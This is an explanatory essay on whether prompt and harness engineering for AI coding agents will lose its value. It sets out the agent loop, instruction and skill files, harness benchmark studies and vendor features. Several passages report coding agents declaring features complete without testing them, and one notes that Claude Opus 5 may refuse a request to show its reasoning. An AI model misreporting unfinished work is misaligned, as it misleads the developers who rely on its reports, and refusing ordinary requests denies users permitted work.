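# Whether prompt and harness engineering for AI coding tools will be automated away

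## What prompt and harness engineering are, and the argument that they will disappear

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can read files, run commands and change code until a task is done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Programmers who use these agents every day learn how to word a request, what to write down about the project beforehand, and which tests to put around the model so that mistakes show up early. Prompt engineering is choosing the wording and content of the text that goes to the model. Since early 2026, programmers have used "harness engineering" for the wider job of building what surrounds the model.

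Some of them think this know-how will be useful only for a while. They expect whatever works to be built into the tools or the models soon, so that nobody will pay extra for a person who knows it. Judging that prediction takes some knowledge of what happens inside an agent.

### How a coding agent works

A language model only takes in text and produces text, so a separate program has to carry out any actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The program combines the user's request and some other text into one input and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the program to do something, such as list the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the output to the end of the input, and sends the whole input back. This repeats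 until the model returns a message with no tool call.

A model's context is all the text it receives at a given step, including the user's request. Codex sends the full conversation again at every step, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. If a fact about the project is in neither the context nor the model's training, the model can't use it until a tool call adds it to the context.

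The context has a maximum size, the context window, but adding text causes problems well before that limit. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that models recall details less accurately as the context grows. It attributes this partly to the architecture, in which the model relates every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. Models have also seen fewer long texts than short ones in training. The article recommends looking for the "smallest possible set of high-signal tokens" that gets the wanted behaviour, so much of the skill is in deciding what to leave out.

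### One bug fix, step by step

Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, describes a fictional company's code repository that is a useful example here. It contains a web application, a Python service, and a client library that a script generates from a schema file (a formal description of the data the service accepts). Suppose the service crashes whenever a customer leaves the phone number blank. A developer tells the AI coding tool that creating a customer without a phone number causes a server error and should succeed. This message is a prompt in the everyday sense, and it sets the goal at the start of the task.

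The model receives more than those words. Codex first gives it OpenAI's own instructions, the list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current folder, and the project's instruction file. An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, is one the agent reads when it starts work on a project. On their website, AGENTS.md's maintainers call the format a "README for agents" and count more than 60,000 open-source projects that use it. In Kearns's example, the file gives the exact commands for testing the Python service and warns against editing the generated client by hand. He contrasts those commands with "Run the tests before submitting," which leaves the agent to work out which tests to run and from which folder.

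When the loop runs, the model requests a search for the code that creates customers, reads the file, and edits the line that assumes a phone number. The developer specified none of these steps and didn't need to. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists a similar sequence for the request "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit, and run the tests again.

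The schema file also lists the phone number as required, so it has to change too, and then someone has to regenerate the client. Suppose the team keeps its procedure for schema changes in a skill file, a packaged set of instructions or scripts that the agent loads only when a task calls for it. Agent Skills, the site run by the format's maintainers, describes three stages of loading. At startup, the agent gets only each skill file's name and description. When a task matches a description, it reads the full instructions. Then it follows them and runs any included scripts. The agent therefore loads the schema instructions partway through this job, and on most other jobs the skill file takes up only a line or two of context.

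Finally, the agent runs the service's test suite, and one test fails because another function still requires a phone number. The error message goes into the context, the model makes a second edit, and the suite passes. The loop ends when the model returns a message to the developer.

A test result comes from running the code, whereas prompts, instruction files and skill files are text that the model may or may not follow. Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* makes the same distinction about hooks, which are actions that the tool triggers automatically at fixed moments, such as after every file edit. A written rule against editing a file is "a request, not a guarantee", while a hook that blocks the edit enforces the rule. But a test covers only the cases somebody thought to include, so a suite with no case for a blank phone number can pass with the original bug still in place.

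### The harness and its two parts

The harness is everything in an agent except the model. Many writers call it a "scaffold" or "scaffolding". In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler (2026) writes this as Agent = Model + Harness and draws three rings with the model at the centre.

The ring next to the model is the built-in harness, which the tool's maker ships. It consists of the system prompt (the maker's standing instructions to the model), the loop and the standard tools. It involves a lot of engineering that users never see. Bolin explains, for example, that OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation only if the new input begins with exactly the same text as the old one. Without this reuse, the computation needed for a long session would grow with the square of its length. An early version of Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, so the beginnings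 stopped matching and the servers couldn't reuse the earlier work. A programmer using Codex to fix a phone-number bug didn't need to know about this, though OpenAI's engineers did.

The outer ring is the user harness, the part that a user or team adds for its own code: instruction files, skill files, tests, hooks, and linters (programs that check code for style and common errors). There is now a lot to learn about it. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) lists seven ways to instruct Claude Code, which differ in when the text loads, whether it survives a long session, and how much authority it carries. Most of the dispute over whether human expertise will last concerns this outer ring, because few people build the inner one.

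### From prompts to context to harnesses

Between 2022 and 2024 most of the attention went to wording. Users collected phrases and templates, and researchers found that asking a model to write out its reasoning improved its answers. In *Prompting, Scaffolding, Post-Training*, loafengr traces this work from the first chain-of-thought prompts of 2022 to early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning. In June 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy both endorsed the term "context engineering" over "prompt engineering." Willison (2026), whose weblog collects these exchanges, had defended the older term but conceded that most people understood it as "a laughably pretentious term for typing things into a chatbot." The prompt engineer Riley Goodside had already used "context engineering" in January 2023 for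 the part of prompt engineering that involves selecting the material, as distinct from writing clear instructions.

In *My AI Adoption Journey*, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto (2026) described in February 2026 how he came to use coding agents on his terminal program, Ghostty. At first he did his work by hand and then fought an agent until it produced an equal result, which he found miserable. He learned to split the work into small, clear tasks, to separate planning from execution when the request is vague, and to give the agent a way to check itself. He later adopted a practice he named "harness engineering," in which he responds to each agent mistake by building a fix meant to ensure that the agent "never makes that mistake again." For simple mistakes, such as running the wrong command, he adds a line to the instruction file. For others he writes a tool, such as a script that takes screenshots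 or runs a chosen part of the tests.

Each line in Ghostty's instruction file addresses a specific bad behaviour by the agent, and Hashimoto reports that the file almost completely fixed them. He didn't measure the effect, so this is one expert's impression of one project. The term "harness engineering" caught on anyway. OpenAI soon used it in the title of an article about a large application its staff had built with agents, though the word "harness" appeared only once in the text. In her first memo on the subject, *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler guessed that OpenAI had borrowed the term from Hashimoto as an afterthought.

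### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting this expertise to lose its value runs as follows.

1. Good prompts and harnesses make a difference worth having.
2. The practices behind the difference are mostly general, so people can find them once and share them.
3. Tool makers, model training or automatic search will find these practices and build them in.
4. What remains needs no scarce human skill.

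Therefore expertise in directing coding agents will not keep its value.

If the first premise were false, there would be no expertise to lose. It also supports the third, because tool makers have more reason to build in a practice that makes a large difference than one that makes a small difference. Defending the know-how by pointing to how much it helps therefore also lends some support to the prediction that tools will absorb it.

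Hashimoto's experience seems to support the second premise for general practices, but much less for the contents of a working harness. His rules about splitting tasks and checking work hold for any project, and he admits that other people were already saying the same when he worked them out. The lines in his instruction file are specific to Ghostty. They are local knowledge, meaning facts, standards and aims that belong to one project or team and cannot be built into a general tool in advance. "Prevent every mistake from recurring" is a general practice, but what counts as a mistake varies from one codebase to the next.

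The third premise offers three routes, any one of which would be enough. Tool makers have clearly started. Claude Code has a command that drafts the instruction file and a memory feature that saves notes between sessions. Model makers also train for the job; Hashimoto says coding models tend to use tools because their makers trained them to. The third route is harness optimisation, an automatic search, usually by another AI agent, for changes to a harness that raise a measured score. It depends on a verifier, which is whatever decides whether a piece of work is correct, such as a test suite or a human reviewer. The search can't work where nobody can write down what correct means, because there is no score to raise.

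Users build some of these practices into their tools themselves. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* suggests that people who check an agent's work by hand should write those steps into a skill file so that the agent can do the checking. Any colleague can then copy the file.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. The other three, if true, show only that general know-how becomes freely available. *The AI engineering skills map in detail using coding agents*, from the online school DeepLearning.AI, lists what programmers do once agents write the code: they decide what to build, design the architecture, write the specification and verify the result. Readers who think most competent people can do this will accept the conclusion, while those who think the ability is rare can grant the other premises and still reject it. The conclusion can also be made true by defining "directing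 agents" to exclude deciding what to build, but it is then much less interesting.

### Three different outcomes

"It will be automated away" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

A practice can become unnecessary without any software taking it over. Early ChatGPT users, for example, tried telling the model to take a deep breath or to play a role. According to *AI Scaffolding Is Becoming a Commodity* (2026), a post on a personal blog, a clear statement of intent was usually enough from GPT-4 onward. Anthropic now tells Claude Code users that they "don't need perfect prompts."

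Software can also take over a practice that remains necessary. When a long session is about to overflow the context window, the conversation has to be replaced with a shorter version, a step known as compaction. In an early version of Codex, the user had to notice the problem and type a command. Codex now compacts the conversation automatically once it passes a set length. Doing this well is still hard, because a bad summary drops details that turn out to matter later. OpenAI's engineers now handle that difficulty, but users of coding tools still have to deal with some of it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's automatic summaries may lose instructions from early in a session, and advises users to keep lasting rules in the instruction file.

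Finally, a technique can still work and remain in use after knowing it stops earning people a premium. Hashimoto's rule may be an example. Anthropic's manual for extending Claude Code now has a table of triggers, and the first row recommends adding a convention or command to CLAUDE.md when the agent gets it wrong twice. An experienced programmer came to the rule only after much trial and error with agents, and a beginner can now read it in a minute. The premium may not have gone, however, because users still need the judgement to see that an agent has made a mistake, and the manual provides no evidence about wages or prices.

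The argument's conclusion is about the value of skills. Any of these outcomes can remove the market value of one skill, but none determines what happens to related skills. If software takes over the summarising, a programmer may have more time for work that nobody has automated.

### Who holds the view, and who rejects it

Ordinary users make the whole argument most plainly. In June 2025 freehorse, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, asked what would happen to all the skill once newer models needed different scaffolding, and warned against acquiring "skills that are soon to be redundant." The commenter thought most of the previous year's prompting techniques were already redundant and had taught nothing deep. This is one anonymous developer's opinion, but the worry is common.

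Well-known people in the field tend to hold part of the argument. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, goes furthest on the third premise. According to *All insights*, a listener's notes on a podcast interview, his team has a framed copy of "The Bitter Lesson" on its wall. In that essay, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods backed by more computation keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. Cherny classes all the code around the model as scaffolding. He said engineers can work on it now for a gain of perhaps 10 to 20 percent in some area, "or you just wait for the next model." A transcript of the interview, Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, also quotes him as saying, "There is no part of Claude Code that was around six months ago." Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, leans the same way. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time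 Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he criticized much of the earlier work on multi-agent systems as "very heuristic" and inconsistent with Sutton's lesson.

Cherny does not conclude that users' expertise is worthless, though. When asked why Anthropic still hires developers, he answered, "Someone has to prompt the Claudes," and added that great engineers matter more than ever (Willison, 2026). In June 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that anyone who has to do a task should build a skill file for similar tasks in future. These statements are consistent with the six-month lifespan if it applies to the built-in harness, which his own team writes and rewrites.

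Anthropic's engineers take a middle position in their piece on context. They find that "smarter models require less prescriptive engineering," but expect careful rationing of context to stay central. *AI Scaffolding Is Becoming a Commodity* accepts the trend but denies the fourth premise in its subtitle, which describes human work as "moving to boundary judgment." Osmani, in *Loop engineering*, thinks the programmer's job is shifting from prompting the agent to designing the system that prompts it. He quotes the developer Peter Steinberger: "You should be designing loops that prompt your agents." Osmani calls himself sceptical and warns about the cost in tokens. If he's right, prompting by hand will lose its value and harder work will replace it, though that work could later be automated too.

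Böckeler rejects the argument most directly. She writes that a harness is an attempt to make explicit what an experienced developer brings to a codebase, but that "it can only go so far" because an agent has no memory of the organisation and does not know which conventions matter and which are just habit. She calls building the outer harness "an ongoing engineering practice, not a one-time configuration." An earlier memo on the same site, *The role of developer skills in agentic coding*, lists cases where a developer had to step in and steer, and calls the abilities involved "the skills we have to preserve and train for."

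Both camps have a commercial interest in their position. Anthropic gains if its tool looks easy to use, and Böckeler's employer, Thoughtworks, is a consultancy that sells engineers' experience. Hashimoto, who says he doesn't work for, invest in or advise any AI company, is less sure than either. He writes that knowing when not to use an agent saved him a lot of time. But models improve so fast that he constantly has to revisit that knowledge, and he expects to laugh at his own post before long.

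## How much the harness matters when the model stays the same

The first premise is that good prompts and harnesses improve results enough to matter. To test this for harnesses, researchers run the same model on the same tasks in two or more harnesses and compare the share of tasks it solves in each. They nearly always swap the built-in harness, since anyone can download one.

LangChain, which makes software for building and monitoring agents, got one of the larger gains. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) reports that the company's coding agent went from 52.8 to 66.5 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, while using the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. The agent moved from just outside the top 30 of the public ranking into the top five.

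The original agent's most common failure was to write a solution, reread its own code, decide it looked fine and stop. Trivedy added instructions to plan, build, test against the original request and fix what failed. He also added a hook that sent the agent back for another check when it was about to finish. Other new code listed the folders and installed programs at the start, warned the agent when time was running short, and suggested that it reconsider its approach after many edits to the same file. He set the model's reasoning to its highest level for planning and checking, and to a lower level for the work in between.

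The gain comes to about twelve tasks out of 89. It's hard to know how much would carry over to ordinary work, because some of the changes prepare the agent specifically for the benchmark. The prompt told the agent that automated tests would grade its work and that it should follow file paths exactly. The time warnings helped because the benchmark has strict time limits, and Trivedy admits that real coding usually doesn't. He also found the agent's mistakes by studying its runs on this benchmark, and he gives no score on held-out tasks.

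### What can look like a harness effect

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. Ten runs of the same setup gave scores up to 6 points apart.

Differences between harnesses are harder to detect on small task sets. Liu and Han found that two runs on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified typically disagreed on about six of them. If two harnesses are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, so all six will favour the same harness one time in 32. Even a result that lopsided would only just meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. They calculate that detecting a true 5-point difference 80% of the time takes about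 445 tasks.

The same arithmetic applies to a widely cited comparison from Composio, a company that supplies connections between agents and business software. Dash (2026), in *8 Best AI Agent Harnesses in 2026*, ran one model, Kimi K3, through eight harnesses on 25 tasks. The best harness, Oh My Pi, passed 22 (88 percent), and the worst, Codex, passed 17 (68 percent). Zaninotto (2026), in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, calls this almost the only thing anyone in the field has properly measured. But Oh My Pi failed only the three tasks that every harness failed, so the two harnesses differed on just five tasks, all in Oh My Pi's favor. If they were equally good, all five would favor the same harness one time in sixteen by chance, and the gap between the best and worst of eight harnesses tends to be wider than the gap between two picked in advance. The tasks were also things like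 updating spreadsheets and repairing calendar entries, so the result is weak evidence about coding.

Time limits can also look like a harness effect. When Trivedy ran the model at its highest reasoning setting throughout, it kept running out of time and scored 53.9 percent, compared with 63.6 percent one setting lower. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) stopped each run after twenty minutes and graded whatever code it had written. Of 81 runs that hit the limit, 22 had already produced a correct fix. A benchmark that counts every timeout as a failure would have marked them wrong.

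The computer an agent runs on can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test that changed only the machine's resources and kept the model, harness and tasks the same. Success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 6 points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones. Some runs had crashed when memory use briefly exceeded the limit, and extra room also let the agent install large libraries that wouldn't otherwise fit. Anthropic recommends scepticism about any lead under 3 points unless the setups match.

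A harness can also score higher by using more computation, for instance by letting the model take more steps. The size of this effect is hard to predict, because using more computation often doesn't lead to more success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three harnesses with two models on 50 tasks. Pass rates within a model differed by at most 8 points, mostly within the noise, while the tokens used per solved task differed about fortyfold. The paper also cites a case where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1 percent in one harness and 57.8 percent in another, even though the lower-scoring harness used 65 times as much input.

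### Comparisons across many harnesses

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. Its current version runs seven harnesses with ten models on 274 general work tasks, plus a smaller set involving images and other media. A program checks the finished files and gives partial credit. On the general tasks, nine of the ten models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. No harness was best for every model.

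They ran each combination only once, and the ranking has already changed substantially. The first version, from May 2026, had 106 tasks. Greyling, in *Agent = Model + Harness*, reports that Nanobot led it with 76.2 and OpenClaw scored 52.4. In the revised version, Nanobot comes last and OpenClaw is within a point of the leader. The tasks and models changed in between, so both rankings could be right, but a developer could have predicted little about the later test from Nanobot's 24-point lead over OpenClaw in May.

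Yao and colleagues also measured how much it helps to match the harness to the model. They chose the best harness for each model on one set of tasks and then tested those choices on other tasks. Compared with using a single harness for every model, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points and left average scores almost unchanged, which is a small gain given how much testing it takes to find the best matches.

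Liu and Han's study is the most useful here because they reran the same model in the same harness as a control, which most other studies lack. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model a command line and little else. On the 45 hard tasks, rerunning the same model in the same harness typically changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks, and so did switching harnesses. Switching models changed the outcome of 26 percent. Averaged over the seven models, no two harnesses differed by more than 1.5 points.

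Some pairings of model and harness did show real effects. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent. The likely cause is that when a reply hits the maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue and OpenCode doesn't. As a result, 34 OpenCode attempts ended mid-reply, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set.

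Other studies that compare the harness's effect with the model's disagree widely. *How good is your harness?* concludes that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which pools many benchmarks, finds the range of model effects 5.2 times as wide as the range of harness effects. These ratios depend heavily on which models and harnesses are included, because a single weak model or badly connected harness widens the range for its group.

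Claw-SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, illustrates the second problem. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites its finding that the choice of harness changes scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. But each harness needs an adapter, the code that connects it to the benchmark. Liu and Han point out that one harness in that study scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 percent with a full one. Some of the 27.4 points may therefore come from differences in how carefully the adapters were written.

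### Models in the harness they were trained with

A model probably does best in its maker's own harness. OpenAI's Codex, for example, edits files with a tool called apply_patch. The model writes a patch that names the file, quotes a few nearby lines to locate the change, and marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus. Other harnesses have an editing tool that takes the exact old text and its replacement. OpenAI gives its coding models a lot of practice with the Codex format during training. In another harness, the model has to work from a written description of an unfamiliar tool, and each malformed edit wastes a step.

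Habits like this cause trouble. When Yao and colleagues looked into Qwen's poor results in Goose, they found 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't have, 68 of them to "read" or "read_file". In Goose, the model is meant to read text files through the command line. Qwen made no such mistakes in OpenCode, which has a read tool. Liu and Han cite another study in which models fine-tuned on one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to a different one.

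The leading models, though, showed little advantage from running in their makers' harnesses. Arjmandi ran 80 private tasks with each model in its maker's harness and in a neutral one from LangChain. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8 percent in its maker's harness and 50.0 percent in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6 and 54.4 percent, respectively. The uncertainty is large enough that either harness could be better by several points. In its maker's harness, Opus did 9 points worse on tasks from real codebases and 24 points better on programming contest problems, but Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the data, so it needs a fresh test.

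Harness-Bench supports the same conclusion. All three GPT-5.6 models scored lower in OpenAI's Codex than in Anthropic's Claude Code on general tasks, but higher on the 26 tasks with images and other media. Liu and Han tested Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, connecting it in the standard way in each. Of the 45 hard tasks, it passed 36, 37 and 36 in three Claude Code runs, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the other tasks, Claude Code was about 2 points ahead, which could be chance.

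Osmani goes further in *Agent Harness Engineering*, citing Terminal-Bench 2.0 results in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored far lower in Claude Code than in a custom harness. This is also evidence against the idea that a model works best in its own developer's harness, though a harness tuned for a benchmark should beat one built for everyday use. Strong models can probably learn an unfamiliar editing tool from its description, which would explain why training on one format matters less than expected.

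### How little harness a strong model needs

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, checked whether more elaborate harnesses improve performance, because people doubted results from its own fairly plain ones. It measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model can finish half the time. METR (2026) compared harnesses on this measure and resampled its data many times to allow for chance. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct harness, which is little more than the basic agent loop, in 50.7 percent of the samples, about what we would expect if the two were equally good. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's other harness, Triframe, in only 14.5 percent of the samples.

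Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. However, METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its tests are fully automatic. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex wrote a short report offering the user further help, although no user was present. Some of the engineering in a commercial harness makes the tool pleasant to work with, which a success rate doesn't measure.

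The harness also made little difference with newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 did about equally well on the hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code, although the instructions and tool descriptions sent with every step come to about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent and 16,600 in Claude Code. Liu and Han also modified Claude Code itself, running it with the slightly older Claude Opus 5. They removed the file-editing tools, then the command line, and then tried a release from a year earlier. Each time, the result on the 45 tasks stayed within one task of the unmodified version's.

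Cost still varies between harnesses. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive of Liu and Han's three harnesses cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in success. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the difference was 8 percent. A team that runs agents all day on GLM-5.3-Flash has good reason to care about the harness, even if it never affects whether the work gets done.

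A minimal harness does worse when the context window is small, because it has no way to shorten the conversation. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens and tested a version of the harness that trims old tool results and steps in when work stalls. The number of tasks solved completely rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested windows from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and found that managing context helped less as the window grew. Most of the benefit came from keeping runs from stopping when the window filled up.

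### Whether the effect shrinks as models improve

If better models need less help, expertise in building harnesses could lose its value without anyone automating it. Trivedy writes that the guardrails he added against blind retries and unchecked work will "almost surely dissolve over time."

For repairing bugs, the evidence mostly supports him. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at past SWE-bench Verified results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the OpenHands harness scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. With the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, the lead was 5.5 points. They then ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs. Among the Qwen models, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6.0 points with the weakest to 2.7 with the strongest. But among the DeepSeek models, the weakest gained little from OpenCode, the middle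 ones gained most, and the strongest scored 34.3 percent with it and 33.7 percent with mini-SWE-agent.

A narrowing from 6.0 to 2.7 points on 300 tasks could be chance. The last DeepSeek result is more informative because it rules out the simplest explanation, that strong models score too high for any harness to help. A score of 34 percent left plenty of room for improvement, and the elaborate harness still added almost nothing.

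Small models remain sensitive to the harness. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1 on terminal tasks in a harness designed for small models, but 25.0 in OpenHands. Among the ten models in Harness-Bench, those with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses. Fan and colleagues found that a tool for keeping a written plan helped weaker models solve more tasks, while for stronger models it mainly saved money by reducing repeated checks.

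Average scores can hide the harness's effect, which is one reason not to conclude that it is disappearing. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average in Harness-Bench, and that average varied little between harnesses, but the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 9 points. If nearly finished work is useless to the customer, the harness still matters with that model. However, each combination ran only once, so some of the 9 points will be noise.

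The other reason is that the trend reverses on larger jobs. Hu and colleagues also used ProgramBench, where the agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch, often writing tens of thousands of lines of code. Weaker models scored no higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent, but the strongest did. Qwen3.7-Max gained 8.8 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 7.3. Both gained slightly more with Claude Code.

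Hu and colleagues then added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to see where such gains come from. The largest gain came from subagents (helpers that the main agent can hand work to) that they had written for this kind of job. One, for example, studied the original program's behaviour, and another compared its output with the copy's. These subagents added 5.9 points for Qwen and 4.5 for DeepSeek. General-purpose subagents, with roles such as "architecture design" and "test generation", made both models perform worse. So did compaction, probably because it lost details. Someone who copied standard good practice without understanding the task could easily have made the results worse.

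Hu and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning mode and allowed 300 steps per task instead of the benchmark's usual 1,000. Either choice may have made the harness matter more than it would in normal use. None of these studies ran the same test with the strongest models of late 2026. If those models can rebuild whole programs in a bare loop, the harness's gain on ProgramBench will shrink as its gain on bug fixes did.

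So far, the know-how behind built-in harnesses for bug fixing has lost much of its value with the best models, without anyone automating it. The harness helps most on tasks a model can only just manage, and those tasks change with every release. This doesn't settle the question for the user harness. A benchmark's makers write a clear description of each task and tests to grade the answer, but a developer at work has to supply both, and swapping Claude Code for OpenCode can't show how much that contributes.

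## How practices get built into tools and trained into models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it advised developers to delete instructions telling the model to test its work, like the ones Trivedy had added to LangChain's agent, because the new model does this without being told. If the third premise is right that vendors will build in what works, this will keep happening.

### Two routes from habit to default

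A practice can become a product feature. Some developers used to keep an agent going with a script or hook that restarted it whenever it stopped, a method known as "Ralph Wiggum". Anthropic's *What's new* for the week of 11 May 2026 lists /goal, a command that does the same job by keeping Claude Code working until a condition holds. According to Anthropic's guide to best practices, a separate evaluator checks the condition after every turn. The user no longer needs the script or hook but still has to write the condition.

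In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani reckons that a developer can build a working agent of this sort in an evening with a short script and one data file. He thinks most of what Google and Anthropic have added makes the pattern secure, observable and able to recover from failures.

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said that when Anthropic staff want something the product can't do, they change the product instead of working around it. Employees get new features first, and customers get only those that reach set levels of active users and retention. Wu saw no need for remote control, which lets people steer a session on their computer from a phone. But colleagues kept reporting that they left their laptops running at night and directed Claude Code from the couch, and the team is now building on that habit.

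Training can make a practice unnecessary, whereas with /goal the practice continues but software carries it out. Suppose a model tends to call a task finished without running the tests, so the tool maker adds a line to the system prompt to prevent this. When a better model arrives, the team can run its evaluations without that line and delete it if the results are no worse.

Outsiders can see which instructions were deleted from a prompt, but not whether training made them unnecessary. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* compares the prompts before and after the September 2025 release, which came with the model Sonnet 4.5. The prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169, and the deleted lines included reminders to verify the solution with tests and to run the linter. The post suggests that reinforcement learning had made these reminders redundant. That's a reasonable guess, but a model that is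 better at programming in general might also do these things without specific training.

### Four practices and their dates

In 2022, users learned to ask models to reason step by step in their answers. Agents also need to reason between tool calls, after seeing what a search or a test returned. Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (March 2025) describes a tool for this, which takes no action and only gives the model a place to write down its reasoning before the next step. In Anthropic's tests on simulated airline customer service, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 37 percent of tasks without the tool and 57 percent with the tool plus a prompt showing how to reason about airline requests. The tool alone gave a smaller gain.

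Claude 4 models, released later in 2025, could reason between tool calls without a special tool. Anthropic added a note to the top of the article on 15 December 2025, nine months after publishing it, recommending built-in reasoning in most cases. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model may refuse a request to write out its reasoning, so the old technique can now do harm.

Users can still choose how much the model reasons. The same guide tells developers to test several effort settings on their own tasks whenever they change models. Typing "ultrathink" in Claude Code still raises the effort for one turn, and on 31 October 2026 Anthropic added a setting that turns the keyword off. Built-in reasoning doesn't supply an airline's policies, and much of the gain in 2025 came from examples written for that airline task.

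The job of saving notes has moved from the user to the software. In Claude Code's early versions, a user who wanted the agent to remember something began a line with #, and the tool wrote it to the instruction file. The guide claude-howto lists this shortcut as discontinued. Automatic memory arrived in version 2.1.59 on 26 February 2026, according to the changelog that Claude Almanac quotes. Claude Code now writes notes based on the user's corrections and preferences, and loads them at the start of each session. A month after that release, Sawers (2026), in *Anthropic tests 'auto dream' to clean up Claude Code's memory*, reported on a feature that periodically rewrites the notes, since stale and contradictory ones can confuse the model.

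Automatic memory still depends on somebody noticing and correcting mistakes. In its manual, Anthropic also continues to ask people to write things down themselves, for example when a code review catches something the agent should have known about the codebase.

Models took longer to start checking their work unprompted than the deletions of September 2025 suggest. In November 2025, two months after the reminder to verify with tests was removed from the prompt, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) still described agents that declared features complete without trying them out. Wu told Willison that Claude Code's prompt later included a rule to verify every user interface change, which the team has since softened because it made no sense for small wording changes. The advice to delete "double-check your answer" and similar lines came with Opus 5 in July 2026. Cheaper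 models may still need some help with verification, since Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists it among the points that need attention on coding tasks with Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

The best-documented case is splitting long builds into stages. Anthropic's harness of November 2025 had one agent turn a specification into a list of tasks and another build the features one at a time. With Sonnet 4.5, the harness also had to clear the context occasionally and start a fresh agent, because the model rushed to finish as its context window filled up. Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as having become "dead weight."

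*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes the next two versions. In the version for Opus 4.5, a planner expanded a short request into a full specification, a generator built one feature per "sprint", and an evaluator clicked through the running program after each sprint and sent failures back to the generator. When asked for a video game maker, this harness produced one with a game Rajasekaran could play. The same model working alone cost less than a twentieth as much, but its game did not respond to the controls.

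When Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. According to the March 2026 write-up, this version built a music production program in about four hours for $124, with the generator working coherently for over two hours. The two versions built different programs, so the figures don't measure what dropping the sprints saved. The final check was still useful because the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. Rajasekaran also kept the planner because the generator built a less complete program without it.

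Vendors do build general practices into their tools and models, and they do it quickly. The "think" tool went from new idea to second choice in nine months, and the sprints lasted only until the next model. But these are cases where vendors succeeded, so they can't show how often that happens. In each case, users also kept part of the work, such as correcting the agent or stating when the job is done.

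### What an outdated instruction costs

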